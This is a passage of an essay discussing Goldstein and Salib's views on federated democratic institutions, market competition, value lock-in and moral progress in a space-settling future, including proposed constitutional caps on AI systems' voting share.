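Goldstein and Salib think writers such as MacAskill pay too little attention to institutions. They expect free markets under democratic government to remain the best system even after people settle much of the reachable universe. They imagine many levels of federation, with weaker rules at the levels that cover more territory. A planet might have detailed laws, while a large region of space might have only the rules needed for peaceful relations. In Assadi's terms, this would be either strong coordination or a very limited world government, so it would not rely on defence alone.

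They also worry less about whoever claims resources first. John D. Rockefeller had an enormous early lead in oil and Andrew Carnegie in steel, but neither of the companies that grew from their businesses dominates its world market today. Owners sell resources to people who can make better use of them, and owners who hold out for too high a price encourage others to invent substitutes. When a firm becomes too powerful, a democracy can break it up, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

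But Standard Oil could not defend itself against the American government. A company with 90 well-defended star systems might ignore a court order. It could still sell the systems to others who would use them better, but it would keep the money, and nobody could tax it without its consent.

Goldstein and Salib make a similar argument about lock-in. They note that Finnveden and colleagues assume a single institution with unchallenged military and economic power, which has never existed. Elections, individual rights and the separation of powers are designed to prevent one, and Goldstein and Salib see no reason why people in a diverse democracy would agree to create it. This is a strong reply to fears of one ideology ruling everywhere, but a weaker one to MacAskill's point that individual countries could lock in their own values, because strong defences would let many small tyrannies last without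 any of them dominating the rest.

The same problem affects their hopes for moral progress. MacAskill worries that people will avoid learning moral truths they dislike. Goldstein and Salib answer that people lose a lot by isolating themselves. A prophet who retreats to the desert to protect his beliefs, for example, may die there without followers. People who want to get anything done in a democracy have to argue with others, and may change their minds. But a safe and self-sufficient community could isolate itself and lose almost nothing.

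They do not think their case depends on moral progress, because markets give even selfish people what they want. They concede that locked-in values would be more worrying if a good life is something other than getting what one wants.

Goldstein and Salib's proposals show that competition can continue inside a democracy. If every AI system had a vote, anyone who could afford enough computers could create enough loyal voters to win an election. Goldstein and Salib suggest capping AI systems' total share of the vote, limiting how fast the systems can reproduce, or denying a vote to those that serve only a particular person. They would write many of these rules into a constitution so that a temporary majority could not remove them.

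A fast-growing human community raises the same problem more slowly. If every community had the same number of seats, as the Swiss cantons do, a community with 0.7% of the population would keep an equal say. But its fast-growing rival could then found ten new settlements and claim seats for all of them, so the constitution would also need rules on who may create a new member.
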